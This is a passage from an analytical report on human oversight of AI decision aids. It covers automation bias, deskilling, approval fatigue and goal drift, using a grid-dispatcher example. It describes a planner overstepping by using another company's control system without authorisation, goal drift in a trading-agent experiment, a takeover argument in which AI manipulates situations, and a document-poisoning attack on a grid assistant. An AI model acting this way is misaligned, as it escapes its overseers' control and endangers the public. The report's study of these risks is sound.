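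The formula can't distinguish them because it uses only the operator's actual choices, not what the operator would have done if the planner had recommended something else.

The difficulty remains when neither party is perfect. Suppose the planner makes one mistake in a thousand decisions between two equally likely options. A dispatcher who catches every mistake and otherwise follows the plan has a share of about 1%. A dispatcher who rejects one plan in a thousand at random has exactly the same share, and one who ignores the planner and tosses a coin has a share of 100%. The measure counts any unpredictability as the operator's contribution, whether it comes from knowledge or chance. It also gives no extra weight to a correction that prevents a citywide blackout.

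Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, deal with part of this problem. For a single past event, they compare the operator's final view of the situation with two others, namely the view that the system's information alone would support and the view that the operator's own information alone would support. With D as a measure of distance between probability distributions,

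responsibility = D(final, system) / (D(final, system) + D(final, own)).

The measure equals one half when the system's information and the operator's point to the same conclusion. If both are completely certain, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so the value of one half is a convention in that case. The measure equals zero when the operator adopts the system's view although their own information pointed elsewhere. It therefore distinguishes a perfect dispatcher, who would have reached the same conclusion alone, from one who merely approves what the system recommends. To apply it, however, an investigator must first establish what each dispatcher would have concluded without the system, which control-room logs seldom record.

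The operator's share of the decision also leaves out standby roles. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways human oversight can reduce harm: handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence; error detection; and synergy, where person and machine together outperform either alone. An operator responsible for handover or error detection may have a share close to zero for months and still be doing the job well.

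The formula also leaves out the operator's influence on Y itself. A dispatcher who wrote the planner's rules and later approves all its plans helped determine every recommendation, but under the formula those recommendations count entirely as the system's work.

The share therefore measures how well the system's output predicts the operator's choices, on average, over a period in which neither the system nor the operator changes much. A low share is a good reason to test the operator with a faulty plan or a change of goal, but it doesn't show that the operator has lost control. The argument at the start of this section needs correcting to reflect this. Control requires that the operator's judgement would affect the outcome if the machine were wrong or the operator wanted something else, and this can be true even if that judgement makes no difference on an ordinary day. Whether the operator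 keeps this ability after long disuse is a question about reliance and skill.

### When a person adds something

If operators keep more of the decision than they should, teams of people and machines should do worse than the machine alone whenever the machine is better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for this pattern in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. From these they extracted 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

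"When combinations of humans and AI are useful", a meta-analysis, found that people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but did worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two performed better alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a dispatcher does with a recommended plan. The result depended heavily on which performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better.

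Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same interface, and an AI with the same 73% accuracy, for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, the least accurate operators, who should make the smallest share of the decisions, are also the worst at choosing which decisions to make.

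The kind of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19. That gain, based on 34 effect sizes, was not distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was. A dispatcher's choice among plans is a decision task, while drawing up a plan from scratch is closer to a creative one. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance.

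The studies varied greatly, and most used artificial tasks. They also left out any task that only a team can do. The experimenters set the goal and scored everybody against it, so the results show how much people contribute to reaching a fixed goal but don't measure the value of being able to change it, which is part of an operator's control.

Newer AI has not reversed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 they had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. This shortfall looks larger than in 2024,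 but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely and only 171 of the effect sizes measure it, so there is no good evidence that it is growing. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and errors by the agents could have affected the results.

In the newer data, combinations of people and AI did better when the two divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. This hints at a remedy, though the correlation may reflect other features of those experiments. The result makes sense given the hotel reviews, because a person with a separate part of the job doesn't have to guess, case by case, whether to overrule a better judge.

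A more optimistic reading is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. They found that the typical study had a single session of about 30 rounds, with no practice and no feedback on outcomes. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. Human–AI combinations scored 0.17 below the better of the human or the AI alone without feedback and 0.12 above with it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its output, with combinations scoring 0.31 below without feedback and 0.30 above with it. When the AI gave no explanation, feedback made no detectable difference.

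That last finding may help explain why the Tel Aviv students with the hard task, who had practice and constant feedback but no explanations, still did worse with the strong system than the system would have done alone. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that none of the 74 papers varied feedback experimentally, so it is unclear whether feedback caused the improvement. Even if it did, operators who learned to use a better machine well would usually overrule it less often and in better-chosen cases, which would improve performance but probably reduce their share of the decision.

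### Chess players and their engines

Chess has a longer record of what happens as the machine improves. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion whom IBM's Deep Blue computer beat in 1997, promoted a form of the game in which a person plays with a computer's help, as a team called a centaur. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) recounts that in "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, centaurs outperformed both the best people and the best programs, even though the programs were already superhuman. The players said they had worked out where they were better than their program and where it was better. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) relates from Kasparov's account that skill in managing several engines (chess programs) could make up for weaker play.

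*Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) summarises Kasparov's account of how the human role changed as chess engines improved. At first, people supplied the strategy and computers the tactics. Later, people increasingly did "quality control", checking that the recommended moves fitted their broader plan.

How much of this role remains today is disputed, and the evidence is mostly informal. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and use engines openly. In *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, one contributor counted 126 draws and no decisive game in the world championship that began in 2022, and concluded that people no longer matter at that level. Both sides in those games used engines, so the draws suggest that neither person added enough to beat the other. But the count doesn't quite prove the contributor's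 conclusion, because no unaided engine took part for comparison.

Players who think they still contribute usually point to preparation. A participant in *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a LessWrong forum discussion, describes searching opening books for mistakes that engines don't easily spot, and comparing the advice of several engines whose weaknesses he knows. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* describes a game against the reigning Russian correspondence champion in which the author played a new, human-inspired move at move 12 that he had prepared well before the game. Such preparation is closer to a dispatcher writing rules before the storm season than to choosing each move.

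Deciding when to trust the machine may not remain the operator's job, because a machine may do it better. *Modeling the Centaur* used a simulation to pair Leela, a very strong chess engine, with Maia, a program that imitates human play, and examined how much the pair could gain if something chose well between their moves. In principle the gain was large, but a chess expert could identify only a small part of it. At least in this setting, a network trained by trial and error, without any chess expertise, was better than the expert at judging when to prefer Maia's move.

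Chess supports the claim that the operator's useful share of the decision shrinks as the system improves, though *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* reasonably adds that human contributions can move elsewhere as well as disappear. But chess is the most favourable case for the machine, because the rules fix winning as the aim for both player and engine, and no one has to weigh a hospital against a water works. A player who only wants to win loses nothing by letting the engine choose every move, though one who wants to play may lose the whole reason for playing.

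### The argument from inferiority

Some writers extend this reasoning from a single operator to humanity as a whole. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* ("x-risk" means existential risk) sets it out in five steps. AI systems will become much more competent than people at making decisions. People will therefore hand them most decisions in which competence matters. The systems will often be able to make decisions that nobody handed to them, because better decision-making lets them manipulate situations. If AI systems make most decisions, humans will lose control of the future. A future that humans don't control will be bad by human values. Systems that are cheaper or faster than people could have the same effect, even if they don't think better.

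AI Impacts also gives the main counterargument, that people don't generally seem to lose power by owning software far superior to them, even when it makes many "decisions" in carrying out their wishes. A driver who follows a navigation program at every turn has almost no share in choosing the route but still arrives where they wanted to go. This is a good objection to inferring that "humans lose control" because "AI makes most decisions". As with the two perfect judges, whether people could still correct or redirect the machine is a separate question from how many decisions it makes.

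The driver, however, chooses the destination, would notice arriving in the wrong town, and can switch the program off. A 2023 analogy by Ajeya Cotra, quoted by AI Impacts, describes someone who can't judge the help he gets. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and needs an adult to run it until he grows up, but he has no adult allies. Many people apply, and he can't tell from interviews, work trials or references which of them would look after his interests and which are just good at appearing to. The child is in danger because he can't assess the people he delegates to, not because he delegates, since company owners delegate nearly every decision without losing control of the business.

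The counterargument therefore defeats the simple argument that operators lose control simply because their share of the decision shrinks. It is much weaker against the argument that they lose control when people can no longer assess the results, or when the system makes decisions that nobody assigned to it. Past software offers little evidence about either case, because its users could mostly see whether it worked and it did not try to acquire more tasks.

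A dispatcher may be in both positions on the same night, using the same approve button. When the planner relieves an overloaded line, the meters show within seconds whether it worked, so the dispatcher is much like the driver. When the planner recommends postponing maintenance on forty substations to free up crews, the consequences may take years to appear, so the dispatcher is closer to the child.

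## Reliance and loss of skill

Reliance means acting on a system's output, or on its lack of output, without an independent check. A dispatcher who approves a plan without checking it, for example, is relying on the planning system. Every operator has to do this to some extent, because the system would save no time if the dispatcher reworked every step by hand.

Psychologists who study pilots and control-room staff describe two ways reliance goes wrong. *Automation bias* is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion and ignore contrary information, even when that information is correct. It leads to errors of commission, such as opening a breaker on the planner's advice although the meters show the line is fine, and errors of omission, such as missing an overload because no alarm sounded. *Complacency* is monitoring a system poorly because it usually works. The two overlap, and some researchers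 treat them as one phenomenon.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, gave airline pilots in a simulator a false automated alert that told them to shut off an engine, and all of them did. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would respond to such an alert only by reducing the engine's power to idle. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers a device that warned of conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the device missed a conflict late in the simulation, far fewer controllers noticed it than when they worked without the device.

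Reliance can also be justified. It is sensible for an operator to skip a check if the effort would outweigh the expected benefit. For example, people rarely recalculate a spreadsheet's sums by hand, and few would call this reliance a bias.

### Why good results hide poor checking

While the planner is right, a dispatcher's logs look the same whether the dispatcher accepts its plans out of bias, complacency or justified reliance. The dispatcher's response to a bad plan is better evidence, but bad plans become rare as planners improve. If one plan in a hundred is bad, there is a 13% chance that a run of 200 plans includes no bad ones. If one in a thousand is bad, the chance is 82%. A grid company that judges its dispatchers by results would therefore have to wait longer and longer to learn anything about them.

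Asking the dispatchers may not help, given how poorly the pilots predicted their own behaviour. Even a failure doesn't show that a dispatcher relied on the planner too much, because someone who relies on it for good reasons will still occasionally approve a bad plan. Investigators who know the outcome will find it easy to call this complacency. To tell whether it was, they would need to know how often the planner was wrong on plans of that kind, how much time and effort a check would have taken, and whether the dispatcher knew either of these things.

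### The incentive to stop checking

Let p be the probability that a plan is bad, d the probability that a check reveals it, L the loss that this prevents and c the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

p·d·L > c.

Suppose that a check takes three minutes and catches 80% of bad plans, and that a bad plan loses the dispatcher the equivalent of 200 minutes' work. As the planner improves, the same check catches fewer bad plans.

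| Bad plans proposed | Expected saving from a check | Sensible choice | Bad plans carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 minutes | Check | 1% |
| 2% | 3.2 minutes | Check | 0.4% |
| 1.5% | 2.4 minutes | Don't check | 1.5% |
| 0.5% | 0.8 minutes | Don't check | 0.5% |

When the planner's error rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, the dispatcher stops checking and almost four times as many bad plans reach the grid. Stopping makes sense for the dispatcher, whose average loss per plan, counting both checks and mistakes, falls from 3.8 minutes to 3. But if a blackout does ten times as much harm to the public as to the dispatcher, plans are still well worth checking at a 1.5% error rate, even though the dispatcher has no private reason to check them.

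*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) formalises this conflict. A person receives an AI's recommendation and either accepts it or makes the effort to solve the problem independently. Someone who trusts the AI and weighs the effort rationally will sometimes accept the recommendation when independent work would have led to a better decision. The conflict shrinks when the stakes are high or independent work takes little effort, but it disappears only when that work takes no effort. As a remedy, the paper proposes a bonus for independent decisions.

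An employer can anticipate the problem when deciding who has the final say. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a principal who can give authority to a human agent or to an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what the principal wants, but the human can learn about the options by making an effort, and having authority motivates that effort. A principal who wants the effort has more reason to give the human authority, to invest less in the AI's reliability, and even to adopt an AI that may be biased. A grid company that wants its operators to make this effort might therefore rationally decline to buy the best AI planner.

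Dispatchers' attention is valuable when they have information that the planner lacks, such as the presence of a crew at work on a substation. If they only recheck instrument readings that the planner already uses, the company is paying for effort that adds almost nothing.

### The recruiter experiment

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, offers a model in which better AI can lead to worse decisions. A recruiter must decide whether a candidate is good. The AI sends a signal s between 0 and 1, and a parameter a sets its precision, from useless (a = 1) towards perfect as a grows. If a fraction p of all candidates are good, the probability that this one is good is

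P(good | s) = p·s^(a−1) / (p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)).

The recruiter can find the right answer for certain at a cost C, where a correct decision is worth 1. This is worthwhile only if the probability lies between C and 1 − C. Outside that range, the recruiter follows the AI.

Suppose half the candidates are good and C is 0.2. With an AI that is right 65% of the time by itself, the recruiter investigates 90% of cases, and almost 99% of all decisions are correct. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the recruiter investigates 60% of cases, and accuracy falls to 96%. At 85%, the recruiter investigates only 32% of cases and accuracy is still 96%, so the improvement in the AI saves a lot of effort but doesn't make the decisions better. Accuracy rises again once the AI is nearly perfect.

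The accuracy of the recruiter and AI together is therefore U-shaped. It starts high because Dell'Acqua assumes that a recruiter who makes an effort is never wrong, so even a useless AI can do no harm. He acknowledges that this is a simplification and expects a J-shape if effort helps but doesn't guarantee the right answer.

To test the idea, he hired 181 professional recruiters and gave each 44 job applications for a software post. The recruiters had to say whether each candidate's mathematics was good enough for an interview. He knew the right answers because he had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, which had measured each person's mathematical ability. He paid the recruiters their usual hourly rate (about $40 on average) and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

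One group had no AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and Dell'Acqua told them roughly how good it was. All the recruiters assessed four applications without help and then practised on eight more, with feedback after each. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, on which recruiters got no feedback, and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures below adjust for differences between the recruiters.

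| AI's accuracy alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Followed the AI | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | – | 20 seconds |
| 75% | 75% | 53% | 30 seconds |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters did better with an AI that was 75% accurate than with one that was 85% accurate. But on the yes-or-no decision, the two groups differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p is about 0.5). The conclusion depends on a second measure, scored from 1 to 10, that gave credit for being confident when right. Recruiters with the 75% AI scored about 0.2 higher on it, with p between 0.05 and 0.06.

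The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent nine or ten seconds longer on each application than those with no AI. But recruiters with the better AI didn't spend significantly less time or click on significantly fewer parts of the application than those with no AI. It is at least as accurate to say that the weaker AI made recruiters more attentive as that the better AI made them less attentive.

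The recruiters' accuracy is hard to reconcile with how often they followed the AI. If they disagreed with a 75%-accurate AI in 47% of cases, they could be right at most 78% of the time, and only by spotting every one of its mistakes. They were right 75% of the time, although people without AI were right only 72% of the time. Either the recruiters were extremely good at spotting the AI's errors, or "following" means something narrower than giving the same answer.

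Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, makes a more basic objection: the better AI would have scored 85% alone, but the recruiters using it scored only 74%, so if anything they relied on it too little. He also notes that the instructions for the two AIs differed in several words as well as in the percentage (the better one had performed "very well", the weaker one "well"), so it is unclear what the recruiters reacted to. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

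Collins's objection also shows a difference between the model and the experiment. In the model, people who make an effort always find the right answer, but in the experiment, recruiters relying only on their own effort did worse than either AI. They resemble the Tel Aviv students who kept too much of the decision for themselves when they worked with a much better system. People who overrule a system too often can still let its errors through, because they overrule correct recommendations and accept incorrect ones.

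The experiment is therefore weak evidence that better AI leads to worse decisions, but reasonable evidence that people look more carefully when they expect mistakes. Popular accounts have claimed more. Collins quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with the better AI did worse than those with no AI. Dell'Acqua estimated that they did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

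Recruiters who described themselves as highly experienced gained more than the others from the AI that was 75% accurate, but less from the perfect one. Dell'Acqua thinks they were more willing to use their own judgement, which helps when the AI is often wrong but hurts when it is always right.

### What fluent reasoning adds

Unlike an alarm, a planner that reasons can give the dispatcher a bad plan along with a forecast, a reference to the right manual and a plausible explanation of why the obvious remedy would fail. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical attack in which someone corrupts a document that a grid operator's AI assistant consults. The assistant then recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and an operator who is short of time and tired of alerts accepts it because it appears to follow procedure. In such a case, the operator could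 mistake the assistant's explanation for a check on its recommendation, even though both come from the same corrupted source.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports the largest recent experiments on reliance on conversational AI. It coins the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that the answer replaces both intuition and deliberation. It contrasts this with offloading, in which someone strategically hands a specific task to a tool such as a calculator.

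In three experiments, 1,372 people answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an intuitive but wrong answer. (In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.) Some participants could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

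People consulted the chatbot on more than half of the trials. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after it had misled them. According to an Ars Technica report quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, participants accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time.

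The second experiment added time pressure. The third paid people for each correct answer and told them after each question whether they had been right. These changes affected how well people did overall, but faulty AI lowered accuracy in every case. The payments are especially relevant to the economic explanation because they raise the value of checking the AI's answer. They may have weakened the effect but did not remove it.

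"Surrender" is a loaded word for some of this behaviour. Chatbots are usually right about short puzzles, and someone who knows that could reasonably accept an answer without working it out, as they would a calculator's. If they accept a wrong answer that the experimenters planted, their acceptance doesn't show whether they were careless or unlucky. The rise in confidence is harder to defend, because people who copy an answer have learned nothing about the puzzle except what the chatbot answered. A dispatcher who approved a plan this way would probably be slow to reconsider it.

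Shaw and Nave also compared having a chatbot with having none, rather than comparing the same answer with and without reasons, so their headline results can't show how much of the effect came from fluent explanation. Other experiments have tested the effect of explanations separately. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found the same with answers from language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. People relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

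The second finding is worrying for an operator whose planner is improving. If people catch bad advice partly because the reasons given for it are incoherent, they will catch less of it as the reasons become more coherent. A better reasoner will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI's help and found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze. This fits the incentive formula, because such explanations lower c. For example, an operator can easily check "This plan works if the battery is at least 60% charged" against a meter, but would find it harder to check three paragraphs on why the plan is the best available.

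In theory, even an accurate explanation can do harm if it discourages further enquiry. *Attribution and Persuasion* (2024) gives an example in which a person can pay for one more piece of information after hearing from the AI. The person makes more accurate decisions when they can't interpret the AI, because they then have a reason to buy that information. This is a single example in a mathematical model, so it proves that the effect is possible but doesn't show that it is common.

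### More recommendations than anyone can review

Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations an hour and a proper review takes three minutes. One reviewer can properly review only 20 of them. The company can hire four more reviewers, slow the system down, or let most recommendations go ahead unreviewed. It could also tell the one reviewer to look at everything, which leaves 36 seconds for each.

If a system makes 100 recommendations an hour and two are bad, a reviewer who examines a random fifth and catches 80% of the bad ones in that sample will stop about one of the six bad recommendations made every three hours. A reviewer who knew which recommendations were risky would do much better. But if the system chooses which fifth to show, the reviewer is relying on it for that choice too. A faster system makes the problem worse, because at 200 recommendations an hour the same reviewer can examine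 only a tenth.

Programmers who use coding agents already work under these conditions. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, can edit files and run commands, and by default it asks permission for many of these actions. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of the requests, and described the tendency to stop paying close attention as approval fatigue. The figure is consistent with fatigue but doesn't prove it, because careful users would also approve 93% of requests if 93% of the requested actions were harmless and useful. Telling the two apart would require knowing how often users approve requests they should reject.

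Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This looks more like a different way of supervising than like inattention, with users stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. However, users who reached 750 sessions may have been different from the start, and users can only interrupt after they notice something.

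For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners in AI security and related fields. They report that oversight degrades as agents prove useful. Operators review outputs less critically, lose track of what the agent has done, and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. These findings describe a passive loss of control, though they are expert judgements rather than measurements.

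The most serious reported case of rapid review concerns military targeting. *'Lavender'*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine in April 2024, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the Israeli army used an AI system called Lavender during the war in Gaza to mark tens of thousands of people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. The officers said the main check was whether the target was male. They also said the army had manually checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war, found the system about 90% accurate, and then approved its wide use.

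The army disputed this account. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that army analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders have not been able to verify how long reviews typically took.

If the officers' account is accurate, the formula does not justify this reliance. It supports skipping checks when errors are rare or do little harm. An error rate of one in ten is not rare, and each error could kill someone who had nothing to do with the fighting, along with the people around them. Commanders knew from the sample how often the system would be wrong, but not which names were wrong. A person approved every target, but the review was a glance at the target's sex, which could catch only one kind of mistake.

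### Skill and the ironies of automation

In the formula, d (the chance that a check reveals a bad plan) depends on the operator's skill, which this report has so far treated as fixed. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, gives the classic argument that automation erodes this skill. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operator also has to monitor the machine, which people do badly over long periods when little happens, and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, and automation removes the daily practice. Operators of highly automated plants may therefore need more training than their predecessors.

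The planner handles the routine overloads that dispatchers used to learn from. When it fails, the situation will probably be unlike any in its records, and dispatchers will face it with less experience of routine overloads.

Operators may be unable to take over because they have lost track of the situation, even if they still have the skill. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. People with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide for themselves afterwards, and the problem seemed to come mainly from taking in information passively. The experiment was too short for anyone to forget how to navigate. A dispatcher who has lost track of the current state of the grid might catch up in ten minutes, but one who has forgotten how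 to plan a switching sequence might need months of retraining.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments that varied how much a machine did. When the automation worked, more of it improved performance and reduced workload. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation performed worse and understood the situation less well. The harm was greatest when the machine moved from analysing information to selecting actions, as when the grid dispatcher's system goes from raising an alarm to recommending a plan.

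Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, questioned whether this trade-off applies outside the laboratory. They tested licensed nuclear power plant operators in a realistic control-room simulator and did not find it. Unlike students who learned a simplified task that morning, professionals have procedures, colleagues and years of training. Dispatchers are more like the nuclear operators than the students, so the meta-analysis probably overstates how badly they would cope with a sudden failure. However, the nuclear operators had learned their jobs before most of the work was automated, and a dispatcher who started after a planner was installed may never have learned to work without it.

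In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually took away the automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and working out which navigational step came next. A planner takes over this kind of thinking for dispatchers, so if they are similar to pilots, they will become slow at deciding which breaker to open long before they forget how to open one.

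The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can now highlight suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.6 to 10.5).

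Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so it is surprising that their performance dropped within a few months. That may be too quick for a true loss of skill. The doctors might instead have become used to waiting for the AI to highlight an area, and so looked less actively without it. In that case, a short period without AI might restore their performance.

The two periods were not randomised, so a change in the patients, the workload or the staff could also explain the lower detection rate. Three months is too short to show whether the rate would have kept falling or recovered. Shaw and Nave cite the study as a case in which repeated deference to AI can erode unaided performance, but it measured exposure to AI, not how often doctors deferred to it. The study is best read as a warning that justifies a controlled experiment, not yet as a measurement of deskilling.

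### The loop between reliance and skill

If an operator relies on the system more, practises less and loses skill, the operator's checks become less useful, which gives the operator even more reason to rely on the system. In the earlier example, checking a plan takes three minutes, a bad plan wastes 200 minutes, and a skilled dispatcher catches 80% of bad plans. If the planner improves until only 1% of its plans are bad, a check saves 1.6 minutes on average, less than the check takes, so the dispatcher stops checking. After a year without practice, the dispatcher would catch only half of the bad plans.

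Then new wind farms change how power flows through the grid, and the share of bad plans rises to 2.5%. The dispatcher of a year ago would have started checking again, because each check would have saved four minutes, and the bad plans that got through would have made up only 0.5% of all plans. Today's dispatcher would save only 2.5 minutes per check, which is less than a check takes, and so doesn't start checking again when the planner gets worse. All the bad plans, 2.5% of the total, get through. A dispatcher who doesn't check may also be the last to learn that the error rate has changed.

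This is a failure of stable control, since control that was adequate with a good planner doesn't recover when the planner declines. Regular simulator practice could prevent the loop by keeping d high whatever happens on shift, and better explanations could help by lowering c. Losing a skill also doesn't reduce control if its replacement stays dependable.

The evidence is much stronger for some links in this loop than for others. People pay less attention when they expect fewer mistakes, as the recruiters' times suggest, though the size of the effect depends on the task. The evidence that exposure to a decision aid lowers experienced professionals' skill within months comes mainly from the colonoscopy study. For the last link, Shaw and Nave found that people with lower fluid intelligence, less enjoyment of effortful thinking and more trust in AI surrendered more often. But these are mostly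 stable differences between people, and someone who was always weaker at a task may behave differently from someone who remembers being good at it.

None of these experiments followed the same operators to see whether heavier reliance reduced their skill and whether lower skill then made them rely on the system more. Such a study would take months or years. It would need regular tests in which the system was unavailable or deliberately wrong, and a comparison group that kept practising. Grid companies already train dispatchers in simulators, so they could collect this evidence more easily than most organisations.

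## Whether the system keeps to the operator's goals

A dispatcher who has stopped checking plans depends on the planner to keep pursuing the assigned goal. Goal anchoring means that the system keeps acting on the goal and within the limits the operator set, over time and in new situations. The definition concerns conduct, so people can apply it without deciding whether software has desires. It includes limits because a planner can maintain the power supply in a way the dispatcher never permitted.

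### Four failures of anchoring

Suppose a dispatcher wants to keep the hospitals supplied through an eighteen-hour storm. The planner could fail in at least four ways.

- *Misstatement.* The dispatcher tells the planner to restore power to as many customers as possible. A hospital counts as one customer, so the planner reconnects a block of empty holiday flats first. It does what the dispatcher asked for, which isn't what the dispatcher meant.
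- *Mislearning.* The dispatcher asks the planner to protect hospitals, which is clear enough. But in every storm that the developers used for training, the hospitals were in the city centre. A planner that learned to protect the city centre therefore scored as well as one that learned to protect hospitals, and it cuts off a new hospital in the suburbs. Researchers usually call this goal misgeneralisation.
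- *Drift.* The planner begins by protecting hospitals. During a lull, the dispatcher asks it to save money until the wind returns. After fifty cheap switching plans, it goes on choosing cheap ones when the wind is back.
- *Overstepping.* The planner keeps every hospital supplied by logging in to a neighbouring company's control system and using its spare capacity. The goal is right and the result is good, but nobody authorised the planner to operate another company's breakers.

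To tell these failures apart, the dispatcher can give the same instruction to a fresh copy of the planner that has no record of the night so far. If the fresh copy behaves well, drift is the likely cause. If it fails too, the dispatcher can try a clearer instruction, which should fix a misstatement but may not fix mislearning. Overstepping may not affect the results, so the dispatcher has to look for it in the log of actions, and the log has to be accurate. The failures can also overlap. For example, leaving a limit out of the instruction is a misstatement that also makes overstepping more likely.

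### Drift in a trading simulation

*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes the main experiment on drift. AI agents managed a portfolio at a fictional investment firm. Each agent had a goal in its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before anything else), either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. In each simulated quarter, the agent received new prices and a budget, then bought and sold stocks. The profitable stocks were not the low-emission ones, so every purchase favoured one goal or the other.

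They then pressured the agent towards the other goal. An agent with the emissions goal, for example, read news of competitors' high returns and emails from unhappy stakeholders. It also received distracting technical questions and, once it had started to drift, articles praising the fund's new direction. None of these messages told the agent to change its goal.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profits until the firm reached $5 billion in assets, notice by itself that this had happened, and then switch to reducing emissions. The first phase lasted up to 64 quarters and was followed by ten more, so the agent's record could exceed 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words).

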